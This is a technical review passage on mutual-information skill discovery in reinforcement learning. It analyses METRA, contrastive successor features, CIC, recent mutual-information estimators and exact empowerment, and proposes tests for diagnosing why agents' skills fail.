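Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, took METRA apart to find out which pieces matter. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) Write Δ for φ(s′) − φ(s). Using Δ·z as the critic gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the skill and a transition:

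I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[Δ·z] − E[log E₀ exp(Δ·z′)]

The inner average, E₀, is over skills z′ drawn from the prior, which is uniform over unit vectors. METRA trains φ with the same first term but replaces the log of the normaliser with a penalty on length. The paper's first two propositions concern how much this substitution changes.

Because METRA uses a single λ for all transitions, Zheng and colleagues treat the constraint as a limit on the average of ‖Δ‖², and they prove in Proposition 1 that the best φ makes this average exactly 1. If the average were 0.25, doubling φ would bring it to 1 and double E[Δ·z], so the original φ could not have been the best. They then trained METRA on Ant for 20 million steps and found that ‖Δ‖² averaged 0.9884 over 10,000 stored transitions. Individual values varied, and they conclude that φ doesn't respect the limit at every step.

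The proof omits a cap in METRA's loss. A transition shorter than the limit would otherwise offset longer ones by 1 − ‖Δ‖², but the program caps this offset at 0.001. Zheng and colleagues ignore the cap because it is so small, but a smaller cap makes the constraint stricter. Suppose ‖Δ‖² is 0 for half the transitions and 2 for the other half. The average is 1, so the simplified constraint is satisfied. Under the original rule, each long transition exceeds the limit by 1 and each short one offsets only 0.001 of that, so λ rises until the long ones shrink. The constraint is therefore much closer to a limit on every step than the proposition assumes. The measured 0.9884 fits either version, provided that nearly all of Ant's transitions come close to the limit.

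Proposition 2 approximates the log normaliser as ‖Δ‖²/(2d), where d is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, this is ‖Δ‖²/4. For a displacement of length 1, the approximation gives 0.25 and the exact value is 0.236. At length 5 it gives 6.25 instead of 3.30, so it is accurate only for short displacements, which METRA's constraint produces. Zheng and colleagues fitted a line to the trained Ant's transitions and found a slope of 0.2309, close to the predicted 0.25.

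The match requires λ to equal 1/(2d), whereas METRA learns λ. However, with a penalty on the average squared length, doubling λ halves the best φ without changing which features of the state φ records.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the resemblance directly by replacing METRA's representation loss with the contrastive bound. The Ant robot covered as much of the floor as before, so Ant, at least, can travel far without a loss derived from the Wasserstein measure.

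### What the missing normaliser pays for

The policy's reward is Δ·z, which is only the first term of the bound. An agent rewarded with a raw critic can increase its reward through anything the normaliser would have cancelled, such as InfoNCE's free offset. Here the skills point equally often in every direction, so the log normaliser depends only on the length of Δ. Leaving it out therefore gives the agent extra reward for making Δ longer.

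In two dimensions, the normaliser for a displacement of length r is the average of exp(r cos θ) over all angles θ, which is the Bessel function I₀(r). If the agent moves exactly in the direction of its skill, its reward is r, and the full bound is r − ln I₀(r).

| Length of displacement | Reward without the normaliser | Log normaliser | Full bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
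| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.30 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.94 | 2.06 |
| 20 | 20 | 17.59 | 2.41 |

Lengthening the displacement from 5 to 10 doubles the reward, but the mutual-information part rises only from 1.70 to 2.06 nats. The remaining 4.64 of the increase pays for distance in φ's space. (The exact mutual information is infinite for such deterministic, continuous skills. The bound is finite because the critic has a fixed form.)

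METRA's constraint keeps a single step close to one unit, so lengths of 5 and 10 describe movement over several steps. But the program rewards the agent at every step, and the full bound would also reward a long walk if applied at each step. Ten aligned steps of one unit would give a total reward of 7.64 nats and five would give 3.82, compared with 10 and 5 for METRA.

The two rewards differ more for an agent whose steps don't yet depend on its skill. If it takes unit steps, METRA's reward averages zero, the same as for standing still. The full bound averages −0.236 per step, so the agent would score higher by standing still. Zheng and colleagues call the log normaliser's contribution an anti-exploration term, and this penalty on movement is one way it could discourage exploration.

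### Is the reward still a measure of information?

Proposition 3 offers an interpretation of the reward that keeps mutual information:

E[Δ·z] ≤ I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;Δ)

The right side is an information bottleneck objective, which rewards information about the skill and penalises everything else that Δ retains about the transition.

1. The average reward equals the full bound plus the average log normaliser.
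2. The full bound is at most I(S,S′;Z).
3. The average log normaliser equals a term that grows with the length of Δ, minus an estimate of Δ's entropy.
4. The transition determines Δ, so the entropy estimate can stand in for I(S,S′;Δ).
5. By Proposition 1, the average squared length is 1, so the length term is roughly constant.

The inequality holds only approximately and up to a constant, as stated in the proof. Taken literally, it fails when there are two skills, +1 and −1, and each moves φ by one unit in its own direction. The average reward is then 1, but the right side is zero because both mutual informations are 0.693 nats.

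Steps 3 and 5 raise a bigger difficulty. When the skills are uniform over directions, the entropy estimate in step 3 is the same for every policy (ln 2π, or 1.84 nats, in two dimensions). Only the length term can vary, and step 5 treats it as fixed. But Proposition 1 fixes only the average over the stored data used to train φ. For a given φ, the policy can still get more reward by choosing transitions with a longer Δ. Retraining φ then brings the average back towards 1, but transitions that are longer than the rest still get more reward. Describing the reward as a mutual-information bound plus a bonus for length is simpler, and it is exact.

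### Contrastive successor features

Zheng and colleagues used their analysis to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). It trains φ on the contrastive bound and rewards the policy with Δ·z, as METRA does. To choose actions, it learns to predict the total future change in φ, a vector called the successor features, and multiplies this by z to get the future reward. CSF doesn't need λ or the separate procedure for training it.

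The experiments compared the methods in six environments with ten runs each. CSF's state coverage was about the same as METRA's in four of them, higher with a robot arm and lower with the four-legged robot. When the agents had to reach goals without further training, CSF did better on Ant and somewhat worse in three environments, including the humanoid. Overall the two methods performed about equally, and both beat DIAYN, DADS and CIC in most tests.

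Zheng and colleagues changed one part of CSF at a time on Ant. When they put the normaliser back into the reward, so that the agent maximised the full bound, the agent failed to discover skills. The penalty on clumsy movement may be part of the reason. The weight on the normaliser could be another, since CSF multiplies the log normaliser by 5 when it trains φ. If the restored term had the same weight, the reward for an aligned step would peak at a length of 0.41 and become negative beyond about 0.83.

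The weight also affects the representation. Weights of 2, 5 and 10 increased coverage, while weights of 1 or less reduced it. This may be because φ can keep growing when the weight is too low. In two dimensions, with a weight of 1 and perfectly aligned movement, r − ln I₀(r) keeps rising with r. The best length is 1.16 with a weight of 2 and 0.41 with a weight of 5.

Agents failed badly with all three alternative forms of the critic. One form used a Gaussian kernel, which scores a displacement Δ by how close it is to the skill z. (The formula in the paper omits z, presumably by mistake, since the critic has to depend on the skill.) As in the derivation of LSD, this score equals Δ·z minus a penalty on the length of Δ and a constant. The penalty and the constant are the same for every skill, so they cancel in the contrastive bound, and the Gaussian critic and CSF's own critic have identical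 bounds for any φ. They are very different as raw rewards, because the Gaussian score is highest when Δ equals z, so the agent gains nothing by going further. If the agents in this test received the raw score, the bound on mutual information can't explain why CSF's critic succeeded and the Gaussian one failed.

Another version replaced φ(s′) − φ(s) with a single network that took both states as input and could represent more relationships than a difference can. Suppose two skills turn a robot on the spot in opposite directions, returning it to its starting state after each full turn. Every transition identifies the skill, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats. With CSF's critic, the changes in φ around the loop add up to zero, and so does the reward. The more flexible network can reward the robot at every step of the turn. It can therefore capture more of the mutual information, but it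 gives the robot less incentive to leave its starting point.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that mutual information still explains the success of these methods, as part of an information bottleneck. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows them, treating CSF's loss as a contrastive bound and the bottleneck as crucial. The same experiments also support a different reading, in which the useful behaviour comes from what the designers added to mutual information or removed from its bound. The first reading is best supported for φ, which a contrastive loss can train just as well. The second fits the policy better, because the agent failed when rewarded with the bound itself. All of these ablations used Ant, where success meant covering the floor, so they can't show whether rewarding length would help with skills that don't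 involve travel.

### Where METRA runs into trouble

The reward's dependence on net displacement is a weakness when useful behaviour is repetitive. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025) trains skills that repeat after a chosen number of steps. Adding METRA's reward to its own reward made every skill collapse into one short cycle, because METRA strongly favours the shortest period. The combination worked once each method's network also received the other's skill variable as input.

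A designer can also put a length penalty back. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* does this with the reward 1/(1 + σ‖Δ − z‖²), where σ is a positive constant. Like the Gaussian score, this reward is highest when Δ equals z, so the skill's length sets the speed of the movement. To make training easier, the method mixes this reward with METRA's.

METRA has also failed on a robot that is harder to control, a humanoid with many joints. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reimplemented METRA from the original code, and it scored close to zero on every task. It did better only when it was given unlabelled motion data or looked for new behaviour in a restricted set of variables. The 2025 paper conjectures that other skill-discovery methods would fail there too, since METRA was the only one known to have produced useful behaviour on humanoids. The robot and tasks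 were different from those in the 2023 experiments, so this wasn't a failure to reproduce the earlier results.

Zheng and colleagues found that neither METRA nor their own method, CSF, gave consistently stable results in a video game with five rooms whose layout changed between episodes. They suggest that the changing layout, the agent's limited view and the use of discrete rather than continuous actions may all have contributed.

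In most of these experiments, the agent learns its skills before it has a task. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the agent, Wayfarer, instead learns skills while pursuing the task, so the task influences which experience it learns them from.

### Rewarding entropy alone

Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC), which Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CIC*, drops a different part of the mutual information. It starts from

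I(T;Z) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

where T is a transition, meaning two consecutive states. The first term is large when the agent makes many different transitions, and the second penalises variety within a single skill. CIC trains one network to encode transitions and another to encode skills, using an InfoNCE loss that matches each skill with its own transition. But the policy's reward is an estimate of the first term only:

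reward = average of log ‖h − hᵢ‖ over the nearest neighbours hᵢ

where h is the encoded transition and the neighbours come from stored experience. The reward is high when the transition is far from others in the encoded space. It doesn't contain z at all, so the same transition earns the same amount under every skill.

Suppose an agent visits 100 cells equally often. If each of 100 skills leads to its own cell, the entropy and the mutual information are both 4.61 nats. If the agent ignores its skill and picks a cell at random, the entropy is still 4.61 nats, but the mutual information is zero. A reward based on entropy alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) writes CIC's objective with both the entropy and the contrastive term. CIC starts from this bound, but its agents receive a different reward.

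Laskin and colleagues tested CIC on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which has 12 tasks for a walking robot, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Each agent trained for 2 million steps without a task and then for 100,000 steps on one. They did ten runs per task and averaged the scores after discarding the top and bottom quarters of runs. CIC's average was 79% higher than that of the next best skill-learning method and 18% higher than that of the next best method of any kind.

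*Contrastive Intrinsic Control for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* also reports results with a second term added to the entropy reward. The next table gives the average scores on eight tasks from the first version of the paper, with three runs per task, and from this conference version, with five.

| Reward | First version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy and the contrastive discriminator | 0.62 | 0.62 |
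| Entropy and the similarity of skill and transition | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Entropy and the discriminator's uncertainty | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Entropy alone | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The reward in the first row is the closest to mutual information, and it scored lowest. Laskin and colleagues suggest that the second term needed more careful weighting, which is plausible because their entropy estimate is only proportional to the true entropy. They attribute the weak results of earlier skill-learning methods to the estimators and not to mutual information. CIC's success doesn't establish this, since its best-scoring version didn't reward an estimate of mutual information.

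The contrastive loss was still essential. In a test with the four-legged robot, performance collapsed when Laskin and colleagues removed that loss and kept the entropy reward, and also when they kept the loss but used the discriminator alone as the reward. They think the loss places similar transitions close together, so the agent has to do something very different to earn a high reward. CIC worked best with 64 skill dimensions and did poorly with fewer than 10.

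One of their comparisons also suggests that DIAYN's earlier success on a hopping robot may have come from the incentive to stay upright, with little help from the skill discriminator. When episodes ended if the robot fell, DIAYN beat a method that rewards curiosity, but a constant reward of 1 per step beat both. When every episode lasted 1,000 steps, DIAYN and the constant reward both scored close to zero.

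CIC's approach remains in use. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) builds on contrastive methods that reward state entropy explicitly, and cites their results on the same benchmark. High entropy has drawbacks, however. Most of CIC's skills were chaotic, although some fixed skills produced balancing, walking or flipping. Laskin and colleagues warn that CIC's exploration would most likely break a real robot.

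## Would a more accurate estimator give the intended behaviour?

Laskin and colleagues blamed inaccurate estimators for the weak results of earlier skill-learning methods. If they were right, agents should behave better as estimators improve. Estimators have improved since 2022, but none is accurate on every kind of data. Even an estimator that gets the average exactly right can produce a bad reward.

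### A benchmark from July 2026

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared seven estimators on data with known mutual information. KSG and WKL use the distances between neighbouring sample points and need no neural network. MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE train a critic. MINDE-C and MINDE-J use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators.

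The test data came from simple pairs of variables whose mutual information is known. Each variable was then transformed in a way that loses no information, so the mutual information stayed the same. Some tests used Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed or discrete variables, with up to three dimensions and up to 10 nats of mutual information. Others used images, such as two pictures of the same handwritten digit, which share ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if the digit is all they have in common.

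Foresti and colleagues found "no universal winner" among the estimators they compared. In one to three dimensions, the nearest-neighbour methods generally beat the critics, and every estimator's estimates levelled off when the true mutual information was high, even for Gaussian variables. For one-dimensional variables, the critics' average error stayed above 1 nat with up to 10,000 samples and at every network size they tried.

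MINDE-C did much better with 64-dimensional variables. From 100,000 samples, it recovered about 100 of 128 nats when the variables were Gaussian. But when Foresti and colleagues transformed each coordinate so that its values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which leaves the mutual information at 128 nats, MINDE-C recovered only about 50. If an agent were rewarded with such an estimate, its reward could depend on how the designers chose to represent the state.

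The next table gives the errors on images, and on features that another network had extracted from photographs.

| Data | True value (nats) | Error of MINE | Error of InfoNCE | Error of MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, paired by class | 2.3 | 0.40 | Too slow to finish | 0.51 |
| Handwritten digits, paired by brightness | 5 | 2.30 | Too slow to finish | 0.93 |
| Photographs reduced to 16 numbers, paired by class | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
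| Photographs reduced to 512 numbers, paired by class | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | Numerically unstable |

The critics were almost exact on compressed photographs but failed completely on raw ones. An agent with ten skills has at most 2.30 nats of mutual information to measure, often from a compact description of its state. If such an agent stays near its starting point, inaccurate estimates in the states it already visits are therefore unlikely to be the cause.

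Some of the difficulty comes from the data. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). An error of 0.00001 in ρ changes the result by about 0.004 nats when the true value is 3 nats, but by about 0.2 nats when it is 5. At 6.56 nats, ρ is within a millionth of 1, which is close to the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Rare events make batch estimates unreliable even when the estimator computes every log-ratio exactly. Suppose 99% of an agent's skills leave it where it started, and each of the others takes it to one of a million places. The log-ratio is 0.01 nats for staying and 18.4 nats for reaching one of the places, so the mutual information is 0.194 nats. In more than half of all batches of 64 episodes, the agent never leaves its starting place, and the average log-ratio is 0.01 nats.

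### Vector copulas

A copula describes how two variables depend on each other, separately from the distribution of each. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2025) uses copulas to split the estimation problem into two parts.

1. For each variable, the program trains a flow, a network that reshapes the data into a standard bell curve through a reversible transformation.
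2. It replaces each resulting number with its rank in the sample, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
3. It fits a probability density to the pairs of ranks, using a mixture of up to 32 Gaussian copulas. Held-out data decide how many.
4. It averages the logarithm of this density over the pairs to estimate the mutual information.

A perfect fit gives the right answer, because the transformations are reversible. Chen and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 pairs of small images, which they first compressed to 16 numbers each. When the images showed blurred spots and the true value was 7 nats, their method gave 6.53, MINE 5.46 and InfoNCE 3.83. When the images showed rectangles, their method gave 5.02 and MINE was slightly better at 5.39. Chen and colleagues suggest that a mixture of Gaussian copulas was too simple to fit the compressed rectangles.

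This design would suit skills from a known, continuous prior. If the program calculates each skill's rank from that prior, multiplying the fitted density by p(z) gives a discriminator whose probabilities over skills sum to one in every state, so its average reward on new episodes can't exceed the mutual information.

### Diffusion models

MINDE-C measures how much knowing one variable changes a diffusion model of the other. For skills, it would work as follows.

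1. The program adds random noise to the state, a little at a time, until almost nothing of the state remains.
2. At each noise level, a network learns the score, which is the direction in which the noisy state becomes more probable fastest.
3. The network learns one score that takes the skill into account and another that ignores it.
4. The program averages the squared difference between the two scores, adds up the results over all noise levels and halves the total.

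If the state doesn't depend on the skill, the scores agree and the total is zero. With exact scores and the full range of noise levels, the total equals the mutual information.

In practice, the calculation starts from a slightly noisy state, and Foresti and colleagues show how much mutual information this noise can remove. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹ share 10.0 nats, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each reduces this to 6.6 nats.

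This noise would limit how finely positions can be distinguished, much as sorting them into bins does, so the estimator would reward an agent for larger movements. Suppose skill z is drawn from a standard normal distribution and moves a robot a distance of exactly Lz. With noise of one millimetre, the estimate is 0.35 nats when L is one millimetre and 6.91 nats when L is one metre. Rescaling the positions to a fixed spread before adding the noise would remove the extra reward for larger movements.

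A more serious problem is how to turn the total into a reward for each episode. In the two-cell world, with the cells on a line and exact scores, the method gives the correct 0.368 nats. But each episode's contribution to that average is very different from its log-ratio:

| Outcome | Probability | Exact log-ratio (nats) | Contribution to the diffusion estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cell | 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.332 |
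| Wrong cell | 0.1 | −1.609 | 0.689 |
| Average | | 0.368 | 0.368 |

An agent rewarded with these contributions would get more reward by going to the wrong cell, even though the estimator has no error. The contributions are squared differences, so they can't be negative, and they are largest where the skill changes the model's prediction most. A program could avoid this by using the diffusion models to calculate each log-ratio directly, which takes extra computation.

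### An estimator that learns from examples

Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, trained a network to predict the mutual information between two variables directly from a whole set of paired samples. They generated 625,000 sets with known mutual information. Each set held 10 to 500 pairs, and the variables had 2 to 32 dimensions. A second version of the network returns a range of plausible values instead of one number.

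With 300 to 500 pairs from kinds of distribution that the network had seen in training, its mean squared error was 0.28, compared with 27 for the nearest-neighbour method KSG. On unfamiliar kinds, the network's error rose to 8.8, which means it was typically off by about 3 nats, and KSG's rose to 43. In the same results, canonical correlation analysis, a much older technique that detects only linear relationships, had a lower error than KSG at these sample sizes, at 12, although Gritsai and colleagues call KSG the next best method.

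MIST needs no retraining when an agent's policy changes, so it can't lag behind the policy as a discriminator does. But a trained policy might produce data unlike anything in MIST's training set. MIST also gives only one estimate for each set of samples, which doesn't determine how much reward each state in the set should get.

The experiments that introduced MIST and the vector-copula method mostly measured accuracy on fixed distributions rather than using the estimates to reward a changing policy. Gritsai and colleagues did optimise against MIST in one task. They gave a program 32 features, two of which determined an outcome, and it adjusted the weight of each feature to raise the estimated mutual information. MIST identified the right features more reliably than KSG or MINE. However, the underlying data stayed the same, whereas an agent can look for new data that fool the estimator.

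MIST also failed two of Song and Ermon's three consistency tests, those for data processing and additivity. Gritsai and colleagues warn that MIST may need more work before it is reliable as a general learning objective.

*NMINE* (Eerikinharju, Tuononen and Hautamäki, 2026), which presents another recent estimator, changes the quantity being estimated. It divides an estimate of mutual information by the entropy of one variable, to make values from different datasets comparable, and tests this on Gaussian data with one to eight dimensions. Dividing by the entropy of a fixed skill prior would only rescale an agent's reward. If the divisor were instead the entropy of the states, an agent would score 1 whether it had two perfectly distinct destinations or 200.

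### When accuracy helps and when it doesn't

Research on representation learning, where a network learns features for later use, gives reasons to doubt that accuracy is what matters. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen et al., 2019) showed that maximising a tighter bound can produce worse features. It suggests that contrastive methods may instead work because they resemble metric learning, which trains a network to place related inputs close together.

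Mutual information is a poor guide to useful features partly because it ignores how easy the information is to use. Reversibly scrambling an image preserves all its information about what it shows, but a simple classifier will probably fail on the scrambled version.

Ryu and colleagues trained the same image network with ordinary InfoNCE and with the anchor method, which removes InfoNCE's free offset. They then tested how well a linear classifier could identify 100 kinds of object from the network's features. The anchor version estimated mutual information more accurately, but it scored 65.74%, practically the same as ordinary InfoNCE's 65.98%.

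Ryu and colleagues also tried a variant that has the same ideal critic as the anchor method but penalises errors differently. It scored 4.33%, which they think is because it was hard to optimise. Two objectives with the same best solution can therefore still produce very different networks.

Accuracy did help in the protein experiment. The program predicted that two proteins interact if their estimated log-ratio was above a threshold. For one type of protein pair, the anchor method scored a random interacting pair higher than a random non-interacting one 80% of the time, compared with 77% for a yes-or-no classifier. For another type, the figures were 97% and 95%. Ordinary InfoNCE couldn't be used, because its offset makes scores for different proteins incomparable.

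None of these networks was an agent, but the protein test is closer than the image test to the case of an agent rewarded with a log-ratio, because both use the value itself. An offset that does not harm image features can send both skills in the two-cell world to the same cell. For a method like CSF, which learns features with a contrastive loss and then rewards the policy with something else, the image results may be the better guide to feature learning.

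### Empowerment computed exactly

Mohamed and Rezende (2015) provide the most direct evidence that an approximate estimator can be good enough. They compared a variational estimate of empowerment, based on the Barber–Agakov bound, with the exact value in grid worlds of at most 400 states. The agent could move in four directions or stay still, and the calculation looked five steps ahead, which gives 3,125 possible action sequences. The exact method used the list of states, while the variational method used only 20-by-20-pixel images.

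Mohamed and Rezende mapped empowerment at every location in three layouts, using both exact and approximate calculations. Both sets of heat maps had their maximum in the same places, which were the centre of a large room, the centre of a cross-shaped room and near the doors between two rooms. For the two-room layout, they also report a correlation of 1.00 between the exact and approximate values, and an R² of 0.90. If R² measures closeness to the exact values, the approximate values were in almost the right order but were off in level or scale. A uniform error of that kind wouldn't change which location scores highest.

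They inferred from the maps that the agent would behave the same way under either method, but they didn't train agents on both. The inference is safest where empowerment differs greatly between positions. When moves always succeed and no walls are near, an agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is ln 61, or 4.11 nats. In a corner it can reach 21 cells, or 3.04 nats. An error of half a nat wouldn't make the corner look better than the open floor. But where a wall first puts one cell out of reach, empowerment falls by only 0.017 nats, and a small error could change the agent's next move.

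The test also left out a difficulty for skill-learning agents, whose discriminators often have no data from the places the agents avoid. Mohamed and Rezende checked the estimates across the whole map. Their result is good evidence that a variational bound can rank familiar states correctly, but it doesn't show whether an agent would seek out unfamiliar ones.

### How to find the cause of a behaviour

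If an agent's skills all stay in one room, the cause could be the estimator, the objective or the reinforcement-learning algorithm. Four kinds of test can help distinguish these causes.

The reward can be calculated exactly in a small environment such as Four Rooms, with 104 states and 128 skills. A program given the rules of the grid can compute each skill's state probabilities over 20 steps. This gives p(s|z), a table of 13,312 numbers, and Bayes' rule then gives the exact p(z|s). Researchers can train one group of agents on the exact log-ratio and another on the discriminator's estimate, keeping everything else the same.

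If only the agents with the exact reward leave the first room, the estimator was the reason the others stayed. If both groups stay, the next step is to write a set of skills by hand that spreads over all four rooms and calculate its exact mutual information. A higher value than the trained agents achieved would mean that the learning algorithm missed a better solution, while an equal value would mean that leaving the room does not increase the objective.

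To check the estimator, researchers can freeze the policy, train a new discriminator on fresh episodes, and score it on other episodes that it hasn't seen. If it scores higher than the old discriminator on the same episodes, the old one was out of date or poorly trained. If its score is much lower than the reward during training, that reward was too high. Low scores from both discriminators are harder to interpret, because the skills may really overlap or both networks may be too weak to tell them apart.

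This test covers only states that the frozen policy visits. To find out whether the agent avoids a room because of missing data, researchers can steer one skill into the room, add those episodes to the new discriminator's training data and see how the reward there changes. A large rise would mean that the reward was low because of missing data. The reward would stay low if other skills already visited the room.

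One test is to change the estimator and train the agent again. For example, raising K from 256 to 4,096 lifts InfoNCE's ceiling from 5.55 to 8.32 nats. If the agent's skills become more precise, the old ceiling was limiting them. If nothing changes, the ceiling probably wasn't the cause, but the two versions may share another fault. Changing the critic's form can alter both the features and the reward, so it helps to change one at a time. Each version needs several runs, because agents trained on the same reward can learn different skills.

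Researchers can check whether an estimator follows rules that the exact mutual information obeys, by running versions of Song and Ermon's three tests on an agent's own data. They can also recode the states reversibly, for example from metres to millimetres, and train again. This recoding doesn't change the exact mutual information, so it can't explain any difference in the agents' behaviour. The difference could come from the estimator, but it could also arise because one version of the input is easier for the policy network to learn from.

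Published studies have covered parts of this procedure:

| Test | Study | What it compared | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | Mohamed and Rezende | Exact and approximate empowerment across small grids | Whether agents trained on each would behave alike |
| New network on a frozen system | Alemi and Fischer | Bounds on the information in image generators | The system wasn't an agent |
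| Different estimator | Zhao and colleagues | MINE and a variational estimator, with almost equal success on two robot-arm tasks | A task reward was also present |
| Different critic or reward | Zheng and colleagues | Several critics, and the full bound as the reward | Whether the exact log-ratio would have worked |
| Consistency rules | Song and Ermon; Gritsai and colleagues | Estimates on fixed data | How an agent would respond to the errors |

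Strouse and colleagues came close to an exact test in Four Rooms, where agents without a bonus learned far fewer skills than the grid allows. Their bonus helped, but it changes the reward in familiar states as well as new ones. Training the same agents on the exact log-ratio would show how much of the shortfall came from the discriminator, and the grid is small enough that this calculation takes little compute.
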